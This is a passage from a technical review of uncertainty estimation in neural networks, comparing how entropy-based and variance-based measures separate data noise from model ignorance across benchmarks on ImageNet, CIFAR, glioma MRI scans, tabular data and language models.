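Wimmer and colleagues then looked for these problems in practice. They used ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which trains one network and draws new weights from a bell curve around the trained ones. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, predictive entropy and mutual information generally fell, as expected. But expected entropy also started high and fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the data had not changed.

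In another test, they reduced the resolution of the images, down to about 3 by 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs at the lowest settings. Expected entropy rose and accuracy fell sharply, but the ensembles' mutual information barely changed. De Jong and colleagues object that such a test cannot show much about separation, because blurring may make the classes harder to learn as well as noisier.

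The split between data noise and model ignorance also depended on the sampling method. When networks trained on upright and flat rectangles were tested on random polygons, the Laplace approximation put almost all of the added uncertainty into mutual information, the estimate of model ignorance, while the ensemble raised the estimates of both data noise and model ignorance.

### A benchmark on ImageNet

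Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), ran a much larger test. They compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and, for all but one method, ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained each method for another 50 epochs. They tuned each method's settings, then ran it with five random seeds.

Twelve of the methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, produce a spread of class probabilities for each image. For these, Mucsányi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between expected entropy and mutual information. The correlation is 1 if both measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Images with a high noise estimate therefore usually had a high ignorance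 estimate too. Patterns as distinct as those of the blocked view and the sphynx must have been uncommon.

Some correlation between data noise and model ignorance is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the network has less experience with them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement between human annotators with the models' epistemic uncertainty, which they took from a related split. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed the rest to the decomposition formulas.

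The 0.45 figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Even the best estimate from each method correlated with the same human disagreement at only 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods. An epistemic estimate could therefore match human disagreement about as well as estimates selected for that purpose. If imperfect human data lower all these correlations, the true overlap between noise and ignorance could be well above 0.45.

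The results for the main tasks on ImageNet were as follows:

| Task | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect slightly corrupted images | AUROC | Large differences; Mahalanobis method best, lowest score 0.675 |
| Match disagreement between human annotators | Rank correlation | 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods |
| Detect wrong predictions | AUROC | Most methods within 0.014 of an ordinary network |
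| Selective prediction | Average accuracy over all shares of images answered | Above 0.91 for all but the Mahalanobis method |
| Give probabilities that match the error rate | Calibration error | Laplace approximation and temperature scaling much better than an ordinary network |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training classes. It had an advantage in detecting corrupted images because its training included corruptions of exactly the severity used in the test, but this advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, and the Laplace approximation both used extra validation data, which may explain their good calibration.

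For methods with several passes, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of combining the passes into one score and kept the best for each task. The best score for detecting corrupted images was often not a measure of disagreement. The shallow ensemble, which attaches several output layers to one shared network, was the best multi-pass method on this task, but it did no better than an ordinary network when they replaced its best scores with the standard entropy split.

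One proposal is to use a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. The Mahalanobis score and the entropy of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. This is weak evidence that they measure different kinds of uncertainty, since two sets of unrelated random scores would also have a low correlation. The evidence that the Mahalanobis score measures epistemic uncertainty comes mostly from its favourable results on the corruption test.

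The results also depended on the dataset. In nine of the 13 tasks, the rankings of the methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5. But the strong correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates appeared on both datasets.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues reply that a correlation between the estimates doesn't show that they are wrong. If the noisy images in a dataset are also the unfamiliar ones, correct estimates have to correlate. Checking that each estimate rises with its own kind of uncertainty isn't enough either, because predictive entropy rises with both kinds and would pass as both an aleatoric and an epistemic measure without separating the two. Testing separation requires changing one kind of uncertainty and checking whether the estimate of the other changes.

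They ran two experiments:

- **Less training data.** They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, keeping the proportions of the classes constant. The epistemic estimate should rise as the training set shrinks, and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.
- **Shuffled labels.** They randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the training labels, in steps of 10%. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic estimate should stay the same, except perhaps at extreme levels.

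Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so they used the change in the error rate as a stand-in. For each experiment, they calculated the correlation of each estimate with the error rate. Write a and e for the correlations of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, with the experiment in brackets. Their score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, is the average distance of the four correlations from their ideal values:

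error = ¼ [ |e(data) − 1| + |a(data)| + |a(labels) − 1| + |e(labels)| ]

A perfect method scores 0. A method that gave the same total uncertainty for both estimates would have four correlations near 1 and score about 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues applied this score to four datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity. They sampled the passes in four ways, including dropout and ensembles of ten networks. Averaged over the datasets, the entropy split scored between 0.363 and 0.460, depending on the sampling method. The split based on Gaussian noise on the logits scored between 0.507 and 0.729, no better than using the same number for both kinds of uncertainty. The entropy split had the lower error in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and sampling method.

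The table gives the four correlations for ensembles on CIFAR-10. The last column is for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Experiment and estimate | Ideal | Entropy split, newly trained | Gaussian logits, newly trained | Entropy split, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data, epistemic | 1 | 0.958 | 0.106 | 0.734 |
| Less data, aleatoric | 0 | −0.902 | −0.900 | 0.904 |
| Shuffled labels, aleatoric | 1 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
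| Shuffled labels, epistemic | 0 | 0.312 | 0.996 | 0.985 |

With Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate followed the label noise almost perfectly, probably because the aleatoric and epistemic scores both depend on the average logits. To compute each score, this version adds noise with the corresponding variance to the average logits and takes the entropy of the resulting class probabilities. Shuffled labels push the average logits closer together, which raises both entropies even if the epistemic variance doesn't change.

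The entropy split did better, but its aleatoric estimate still failed the test with less data. The negative correlation means expected entropy was lower when the training set was small and errors were common. Wimmer and colleagues usually found the opposite, and the length of training may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds on smaller sets, and networks trained repeatedly on a few examples tend to become overconfident. In a toy example with a fixed number of rounds, the networks with little data learned too simple a boundary between the classes and had higher expected entropy.

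The pretrained ensemble had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for the newly trained one. The three pretrained networks all started from the same weights, and their mutual information was very small, which is consistent with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results for language models with shared training. But the newly trained ensemble also had more members, ten in all, and much smaller networks.

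De Jong and colleagues suspect that pretraining also affected the ImageNet results of Mucsányi and colleagues. Pretraining is unlikely to fully explain the strong correlations, because for most methods they were at least as strong on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues say the networks were trained from scratch.

### Newly trained networks on ImageNet

De Jong and colleagues also trained ensembles of three networks from scratch on ImageNet. They compared the entropy split with a variance split, which uses the variance between networks as the epistemic estimate and derives the aleatoric estimate from the averaged probabilities. The second and fourth rows give the absolute value of the correlation.

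| Experiment and estimate | Ideal | Entropy split | Variance split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less data, epistemic | 1 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Less data, aleatoric | 0 | 0.947 | 0.953 |
| Shuffled labels, aleatoric | 1 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Shuffled labels, epistemic | 0 | 0.015 | 0.635 |

Mutual information changed with the size of the training set and had almost no correlation with the label noise, as an epistemic measure should. The variance between networks changed with both. Both aleatoric estimates also changed with the size of the training set, so an engineer who sees a high expected entropy can't assume that more data would leave it unchanged.

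To save computing time, de Jong and colleagues calculated each of these correlations from a single run with only four settings, such as 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. With four points, even a correlation of 0.9 can easily arise by chance, so the gap between 0.015 and 0.635 is weak evidence that entropy is better than variance. A correlation near zero can also result from a rise followed by a fall. However, they checked on CIFAR-10 that four settings gave an overall error within about 0.05 of the value from ten settings.

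The score also ignores the size of a change, because it is based on correlation. An epistemic estimate that rises by 1% in step with the label noise scores as badly as one that doubles. Toure and Stephens avoid this by comparing percentage increases. De Jong and colleagues point out that they measured averages over whole datasets, and that a good average doesn't guarantee a correct split for an individual image.

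In a further experiment, which they left out of the score, they removed one class from the training data and tested whether each estimate could detect images of that class. Expected entropy should be uninformative here, with an AUROC near 0.5. For ensembles, its AUROC averaged 0.743 over the four datasets, about the same as the 0.741 for mutual information. They suggest that the networks map unfamiliar and familiar images to similar internal representations.

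### Too many meanings for two words

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the problem begins with the concepts. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for at least four quantities: randomness in the training data, randomness in the test data, the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data, and expected entropy. They have used "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights, the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, and mutual information. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ. For example, uncertainty about the weights may be high while uncertainty about the predictions is low, because many settings of the weights give the same output.

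Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and the loss that a wrong decision would cause. As in the loss-based accounts of entropy and variance, uncertainty is the lowest loss that the model can expect. The part that more data can remove is then

reducible uncertainty = present uncertainty − average uncertainty after unlimited further data

If model ignorance is defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove, its size depends on the loss, the training method and the source of the new data. Another million photographs of furry cats might leave a network just as uncertain about the sphynx, while a few hundred of hairless cats could remove that uncertainty. The definition doesn't require stochastic passes, so it also applies to a network that makes only one prediction per input.

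Under this view, mutual information is only a forecast of the reducible part of the uncertainty. Suppose a model has no data about a coin and gives equal weight to every probability of heads. Its predictive entropy is 0.693 nats and its mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy to zero if the coin has two heads, but would not reduce it at all if the coin is fair. The forecast of 0.193 is the average reduction over all the coins the model allows for, and it can be far from the reduction for the actual coin.

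Expected entropy is a forecast of the entropy that will remain once the model has enough data, so it can be wrong while the model still lacks data. Bickford Smith and colleagues give this as the reason the estimates of data noise and model ignorance get mixed. Their explanation fits de Jong and colleagues' finding that expected entropy changes with the size of the training set.

They tested the forecasts on very simple models for which they could calculate everything exactly. With few observations, mutual information was a poor forecast of the long-run drop in entropy, but it improved as the data grew. It was better at predicting how much one more observation would reveal about the parameters. This may explain why mutual information works well for choosing training examples, since a learner that adds a few labels at a time benefits more from a good short-run forecast. In the active-learning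 experiments they examined, predictive entropy was generally the better forecast of the long-run drop, but choosing examples by mutual information led to better predictions.

The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody can train on unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend paying less attention to the split between data noise and model ignorance, and estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would help. They also insist on testing predictions against outside data, because a model's own uncertainty cannot show whether the model is right.

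### A defence of the distinction

Sale and colleagues defended the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues consider the division sound and attribute the problems to the limitations of current mathematical frameworks. Sale and colleagues also stress that the division is relative to the model.

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as random only until someone knows the coin's full physical state. Once the inputs are fixed, epistemic uncertainty has a clear definition. Heiss and colleagues say it is zero for an input when the exact probability of every label is known, even if no label is certain.

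*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, argues that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty directly contradict each other. For example, Wimmer and colleagues disagree with Alamri and colleagues about whether epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the passes spread evenly.

*Position* describes a related problem with evidential networks, which output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. Their epistemic uncertainty depends largely on the strength of a penalty chosen for training, so the values are meaningful only relative to each other.

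The experimental results concern the estimates of data noise and model ignorance, so they don't undermine the definitions of the two. But clear definitions don't help a hospital interpret a high expected entropy for a scan. The scan may be unclear, or the training data may have included too few similar ones. Retraining the network with different amounts of data is a more direct way to find out which than splitting its predictive entropy.

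## Which measure works for which task

Measures of total uncertainty, such as predictive entropy, have worked best for detecting wrong answers. In theory, mutual information and between-pass variance should be better for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and choosing examples to label, but recent experiments only partly support this. The best choice also depends on how the network's random passes are generated, and sometimes one ordinary pass works as well as ten random ones.

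An uncertainty score can succeed in two separate ways. It can rank the inputs correctly, with wrong answers near the uncertain end, and its values can have the right size. Doubling values that have the right size makes them wrong but doesn't change the ranking.

### Testing the order

Suppose a classifier labels five photographs. From the most certain to the least certain, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Several numbers can summarise how good this order is:

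- The two wrong and three right answers form six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.
- Average precision starts from the uncertain end. At each wrong answer it takes the share of answers so far that were wrong, here 1/1 and 2/3, and averages these shares to get 0.83. Dividing by the overall error rate of 0.4 gives the lift, 2.1. A random order has a lift of about 1.
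- The area under the risk–coverage curve is the error rate among the inputs kept, averaged over every number of inputs one might keep. Keeping one to five photographs gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. Lower values are better.

Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, report all of these because AUROC can look too good when errors are rare. With ten errors among 1,000 answers, an AUROC of 0.95 means about 50 correct answers have higher uncertainty than a typical error.

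The area under the risk–coverage curve also falls when the network makes fewer mistakes, even if the uncertainty scores are random, so it is a fair way to compare two scores only if both rank the same predictions.

### Testing the level

If outcomes follow the predicted distributions, the mean squared error over many inputs equals the mean total predictive variance. Entropy can be checked similarly, since the mean predictive entropy should equal the negative log-likelihood, which is the mean of −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label.

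Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives its top class an averaged probability of 0.9 on every photograph. The table compares the uncertainty calculated from its probabilities with the loss if 90% or 80% of its answers are right. The squared error is the sum over both classes.

| Check | Stated uncertainty | Loss, 90% right | Loss, 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy and negative log-likelihood, nats | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.545 |
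| Total variance and squared error | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Both checks detect the overconfident classifier. Neither check works for mutual information or between-pass variance, because no observable loss should equal them. A regression network with a between-pass variance of 1.25 and a within-pass variance of 4 should have a mean squared error of 5.25, the sum of the two, so comparing the error with 1.25 would make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

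Belaid and colleagues test epistemic measures indirectly. They group predictions with similar probabilities and measure the gap between each predicted probability and how often the label occurred in its group. Epistemic uncertainty should be high where that gap is large.

### Binned checks for regression

The overall averages can match even when the variances are useless. Suppose a network predicts a variance of 1 for half its inputs and 9 for the other half, but the mean squared error is 5 in both halves. The mean variance is also 5, so the check passes. Levi and colleagues proposed a finer check in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE):

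1. Sort the test inputs by predicted standard deviation and divide them into bins.
2. In each bin, take the square root of the mean variance and the square root of the mean squared error.
3. Divide the gap between these two numbers by the first.
4. Average the results over the bins.

In the example, the square roots of the mean variances are 1 and 3, and the root mean squared error is 2.24 in both bins. The relative gaps are 1.24 and 0.25, so the ENCE is about 75%.

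A constant offset in the predicted means can also cause a gap. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) points out that one can ignore this offset by comparing the mean variance with the variance of the errors instead.

A network that predicts the same variance for every input, equal to its overall mean squared error, would have an ENCE close to zero, even though its variances wouldn't show which predictions to trust. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), however, describes the ENCE itself as capturing sharpness, meaning how narrow the predictions are, as well as accuracy.

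Binning by uncertainty can also miss miscalibration that depends on the kind of input. Suppose a network predicts a variance of 4 for every photograph, half taken by day and half by night, and the mean squared error is 1 by day and 7 by night. The overall mean squared error is 4, so the check passes even though the network is overconfident at night. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls agreement at each level of uncertainty consistency, and agreement for each kind of input adaptivity. Testing adaptivity requires binning by a property of the input, such as the time of day.

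The check also doesn't depend on which error belongs to which uncertainty within a bin. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3 and the errors are 3 and 1, the mean variance and the mean squared error are both 5. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) includes a measure that divides each error by its own standard deviation. The squares of these ratios should average 1, but in this example they average 4.6. The problem is worst in wide bins, where the uncertainties differ most.

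But narrow bins contain few inputs, so their averages are noisy. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for classifiers and recommends choosing the number of bins for each problem. With 1,000 test inputs, normally distributed errors and perfect variances, the noise alone would produce an ENCE of about 6% with ten bins and 18% with a hundred, so values computed with different numbers of bins are not comparable.

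### Which network predicts, and what replaces the truth

The order tests need a list of right and wrong answers, and that list depends on whose answers count. A user may act on the average of an ensemble or on a single member. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, whose final version appeared in 2025, built a family of measures around this choice. They start from the cross-entropy between the prediction p and the true class probabilities p*:

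−Σ_k p_k ln p*_k = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p*)

The entropy H(p) is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p* is the epistemic part. p* is unknown, so a usable measure needs a substitute for it. Schweighofer and colleagues consider three predictions for p: one fixed network, the average over all passes, and a new network drawn for each input. They also consider three substitutes for p*: one reference network, the average, and every pass in turn, with the results averaged. This gives nine combinations.

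The table shows the values for the sphynx, in nats, without the reference network. Adding the entropy to either divergence gives the corresponding total uncertainty.

| Prediction in use | Entropy | Divergence from the average | Mean divergence from every pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 0.056 | 0.637 | 2.252 |
| Average over passes | 0.693 | 0 | 1.614 |
| Network drawn afresh | 0.056 | 0.637 | 2.252 |

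The bottom row shows the standard split, with an expected entropy of 0.056 and mutual information of 0.637. When the averaged predictive distribution is used both as the prediction and in place of the true distribution, the epistemic part is zero and all of the predictive entropy counts as aleatoric, as Alamri and colleagues also argue.

The last column lists the main substitutes for mutual information. The value 1.614 is the reverse mutual information. Adding it to the mutual information gives 2.252, the expected pairwise Kullback–Leibler divergence that Malinin and colleagues use for regression. The top and bottom rows agree only because the sphynx's passes mirror each other.

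*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues for comparing every pass with every other, because any of them could be the true model, while the average may match none of them. In the sphynx example, no pass gives a probability near 0.5. However, the divergence becomes infinite if one pass gives zero probability to a class to which another gives a positive probability. Comparing passes with the average instead avoids this whenever the average includes the predicting network.

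### Catching wrong answers

In theory, total uncertainty is the better measure for predicting errors, because a network may answer wrongly either when the picture is unclear or when it has not learned enough. If the averaged probabilities of 0.5 are right, the network will be wrong half the time both on pictures like the blocked view and on those like the sphynx. Mutual information ranks the blocked view among the safest inputs because it leaves out uncertainty caused by unclear pictures.

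Schweighofer and colleagues tested their measures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with a hundred classes), SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). They drew ten passes from a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation. The table shows the accuracy in percent when the prediction is based on the average over passes. These accuracies are averaged over the four datasets and over every share of images answered, from the most certain half to all of them.

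| Score | Ensemble | Dropout | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.02 | 79.30 | 79.36 |
| Entropy of one ordinary network | 89.20 | 87.24 | 87.35 |
| Predictive entropy | 90.23 | 86.97 | 86.96 |
| Expected entropy | 90.11 | 86.94 | 86.83 |
| Mutual information | 90.07 | 85.77 | 86.37 |
| Total uncertainty, every pass against every other | 90.30 | 86.81 | 87.00 |
| Total uncertainty, one ordinary network against every pass | 89.46 | 87.35 | 87.44 |

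With the ensemble, total uncertainty from comparing all pairs of networks did best, but it beat predictive entropy by only 0.07 percentage points, and results typically varied by about 0.05 points across five repetitions. Even mutual information did almost as well. The entropy of a single member was a full point worse.

For ensembles, the best measure also depended on which network made the predictions. When one member made them, the best measure was one that compared that member with all the others. It reached 88.24%, against 88.12% for predictive entropy and 87.50% for the member's own entropy.

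With dropout and the Laplace approximation, by contrast, the entropy of one ordinary network, with no random draws, beat the predictive entropy of ten passes. Schweighofer and colleagues think this is because both methods sample weights close to those of one trained network, so the passes reveal little beyond that network's own output. Comparing the ordinary network with the passes improved accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Ten extra passes may therefore add almost nothing for someone who uses dropout only to find errors. This is consistent with Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, in which most methods detected wrong predictions about as well as an ordinary network.

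### Brain tumours

Mosquera Rojas and colleagues ran a similar comparison on MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Their network outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features, an IDH mutation and the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236, with 30 dropout passes at a dropout rate of 0.25. An outline counted as wrong if its overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.7 or less. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, with the lift in brackets.

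| Task | Error rate | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 0.18 | 0.73 (2.37) | 0.71 (1.79) | 0.71 (1.89) |
| Chromosome loss | 0.10 | 0.84 (3.55) | 0.84 (3.70) | 0.68 (1.54) |
| Tumour grade | 0.29 | 0.78 (2.00) | 0.79 (2.00) | 0.70 (1.52) |
| Tumour outline | 0.17 | 0.95 (4.95) | 0.96 (5.01) | 0.95 (4.90) |

Predictive entropy was best or nearly best in every row, and splitting it did not consistently improve the results. However, the test set is small, and many of the confidence intervals overlap. For the IDH mutation, the interval for predictive entropy runs from 0.62 to 0.82.

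The result for chromosome loss is less impressive than it looks. Of the 230 tumours with a known answer, 205 had no loss, so always answering "no loss" would be right 89% of the time. The network was right 90% of the time, but its accuracy averaged over the two classes was only 56%, so most of its errors must have been missed losses. Entropy then mainly reflects how much probability the network gave to a loss, and its AUROC for errors (0.84) is almost the same as the network's AUROC for the loss itself (0.85).

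For the tumour outlines, how the voxel values were combined mattered more than which measure was used. Predictive entropy was clearly higher for poor outlines when averaged over the predicted tumour, but it had no clear relation to outline quality when averaged over the whole brain, presumably because most of the brain is easy to classify. An ensemble of five networks, with or without dropout at test time, gave AUROC values within 0.03 of those in the predictive-entropy column.

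### When the definition of an error favours one measure

*Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) reports a much larger gap between entropy and variance. Its networks make predictions for each node in maps of interacting proteins. Predictive entropy had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the loss at each node, while the variance across dropout passes reached only 0.30 to 0.53. The average distance of the probabilities from 0.5, an even simpler measure than entropy, did slightly better.

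Between-pass variance may correlate less with the loss than entropy does because it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, so it is low for an ambiguous node on which all passes agree. This is likelier than the paper's explanation, that variance peaks near a probability of 0.5 while the largest losses come from confident mistakes, because entropy peaks at 0.5 too. The test also favours entropy, because the loss on a correct binary prediction is −ln of the top probability, which ranks these predictions in exactly the same order as entropy. A high correlation with the loss is therefore weak evidence that entropy identifies wrong predictions.

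Variance is the better measure when the classes are numbers. In *Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), networks store three-dimensional images by predicting the brightness of each voxel as a choice among ordered values. A prediction split evenly between 0.50 and 0.51 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 0 and 1, 0.693 nats, although the possible error is much larger in the second case. Variance reflects this difference, rising from 0.000025 to 0.25. When two images were rebuilt starting from their most certain parts, choosing those parts by variance gave consistently higher quality, measured by squared error, than choosing them by entropy. This is expected because variance and squared error both use squared distances.

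### Small tables of data

Two studies from 2026 use tabular data, such as medical records and bank customer data, and mostly test models other than neural networks. Belaid and colleagues tested pairwise difference learning on 99 small datasets. Their classifier learns to predict whether two examples belong to the same class. To label a new input, it compares it with every training example. Each comparison gives a set of class probabilities, which is used like the output of one pass through a network.

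Rank correlation measures how well total uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones, and it equals twice the AUROC minus 1 if there are no ties. The median correlation was 0.23 (an AUROC of about 0.62) for ordinary models such as decision trees. With pairwise learning, the mean was 0.56 (an AUROC of about 0.78), and the share of negative correlations fell from 29% to 5%. Total and aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.98, so subtracting the epistemic part hardly changed the ranking.

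Belaid and colleagues recommend variance measures over entropy measures. They say in their discussion that variance matches or outperforms entropy, and in their conclusion that it is consistently better. They give no figures for this comparison in the main text, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring variance.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared uncertainty with robustness, which measures how much a model's probabilities could change before its answer does. Robustness does not estimate how wrong the probabilities are. The comparison used 14 datasets and two types of model, naive Bayes and generative forests, which are related to decision trees. For the entropy split, they trained ensembles of ten models on random resamples of the data. They rated each score by accuracy, averaged over every share of inputs the model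 might answer.

A robustness score that changes the model's individual parameters was the best of eight scores on six datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with forests. When the training set was cut to 50 examples and 20% of its feature values were corrupted, the score was best on nine datasets with naive Bayes. This fits the paper's argument that robustness scores help most when epistemic uncertainty is high, because they don't require an estimate of it.

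Their tables also show how little an ensemble can add. The top probability of a single model beat the ensemble's predictive entropy on seven of the 14 datasets with naive Bayes, but on only two with forests. Mutual information beat predictive entropy on one dataset with naive Bayes and on six with forests, in one case by 0.938 to 0.875. A single forest's entropy scored 0.777 on that dataset, so its probabilities were a poor guide to its errors. Disagreement may be the better signal in such cases, contrary to the general preference for total uncertainty.

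### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Schweighofer and colleagues found that measures of total uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs better than epistemic measures in most of their tests, although in theory epistemic measures should do best. They trained ensembles on each of their four datasets and used the measures to tell its test images from those of the other three and from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. Predictive entropy and the total uncertainty from comparing all pairs of networks did best on average. An epistemic measure did best in only one of the 16 pairings, Tiny ImageNet against house numbers. No epistemic measure outperformed the best measures of total uncertainty with dropout or the Laplace approximation either.

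They suggest that these datasets contain few ambiguous images, so entropy is low for nearly all familiar inputs and including aleatoric uncertainty does little harm.

Smaller changes gave different results. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested detection of CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 15 ways at five strengths. With ensembles, epistemic measures were better at the intermediate strengths, and the difference disappeared at the highest. With the Laplace approximation, total uncertainty was better at every strength.

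Experiments on ImageNet in 2023 favoured mutual information. The table gives AUROC values for two sets of photographs. ImageNet-O shows objects outside the training classes, and ImageNet-A shows objects from those classes in photographs that make them hard to recognise. The values in the first row come from a method that collects weight settings by random sampling during training.

| Source of passes | ImageNet-O, predictive entropy | ImageNet-O, mutual information | ImageNet-A, predictive entropy | ImageNet-A, mutual information |
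|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling during training | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.785 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Ensemble of last layers | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.819 | 0.694 |
| Ensemble of whole networks | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.887 | 0.890 |

Mutual information was better than predictive entropy for every method except the ensemble of last layers, whose members share most of their weights. Its advantage was small for the ensemble of whole networks. The choice of images probably helped mutual information, because ImageNet-O consists of pictures that a standard classifier labelled with high confidence, which selects for low entropy.

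*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also finds mutual information more informative, for a lightweight type of ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on detecting CIFAR-10 images. Mutual information was on average 3.4 times as high for the unfamiliar images as for the familiar ones, and predictive entropy 3.0 times as high. Schweighofer and colleagues found almost no advantage for epistemic measures across 16 dataset pairings, including this one, so the result depends on more than the data. In Toure and Stephens' detection tests, the type of network mattered more than the measure.

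Schweighofer and colleagues also tested adversarial images made by attacking only one member of the ensemble. After an iterative attack, that member's own entropy was lower than on clean images, but the other nine networks disagreed with it often enough for epistemic measures to detect the attack best. After a single-step attack, total uncertainty worked better than epistemic measures. They do not claim that this protects a system, and an attacker who knows about the ensemble could target all its members.

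### Choosing examples to label

Mutual information has its strongest theoretical support in active learning, because it equals the expected information that a label provides about the weights. Depeweg and colleagues' regression experiments agreed with the theory on two of three problems. Schweighofer and colleagues got less favourable results with ensembles of five small image classifiers.

On MNIST, Schweighofer and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added the five highest-scoring images in each round. Mutual information was the best epistemic measure, and predictive entropy did equally well. Pairwise divergence and reverse mutual information did worst. Random selection beat every measure until the training set reached about 100 images. They suspect that when networks are trained on so few images, their disagreement does little to identify which images would be useful to label.

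An active learning experiment on Fashion-MNIST started with 1,000 images and added 15 at a time. Choosing images by predictive entropy, or even by expected entropy, led to better accuracy than choosing them by mutual information. Random choice matched the epistemic measures up to about 1,500 images and was slightly better after that.

Expected entropy is meant to measure data noise, so its good result is surprising. One possible reason is that it also falls as the training set grows, as de Jong and colleagues found. Another is that subtracting it from predictive entropy, which gives mutual information, helps mainly when labels are noisy, as in Houlsby and colleagues' experiments, whereas the datasets here have fairly clean labels. There is more reason to use mutual information when labels are noisy, but it is worth comparing it with random choice first.

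### Language models

Entropy can also measure a language model's uncertainty about each next token. Schweighofer and colleagues note that because these models are so large, recent work has focused on the entropy of a single model, which doesn't include disagreement between models with different weights. Entropy over whole answers also counts differences in wording. If a model answers a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" equally often, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.099 nats, although the model always names the same city. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups, which is zero here. It would also be zero if the model always named the same wrong city. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language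 Models* (2026) proves that predictive entropy can come arbitrarily close to chance at telling true answers from false ones. The proof constructs a model for which this happens, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.
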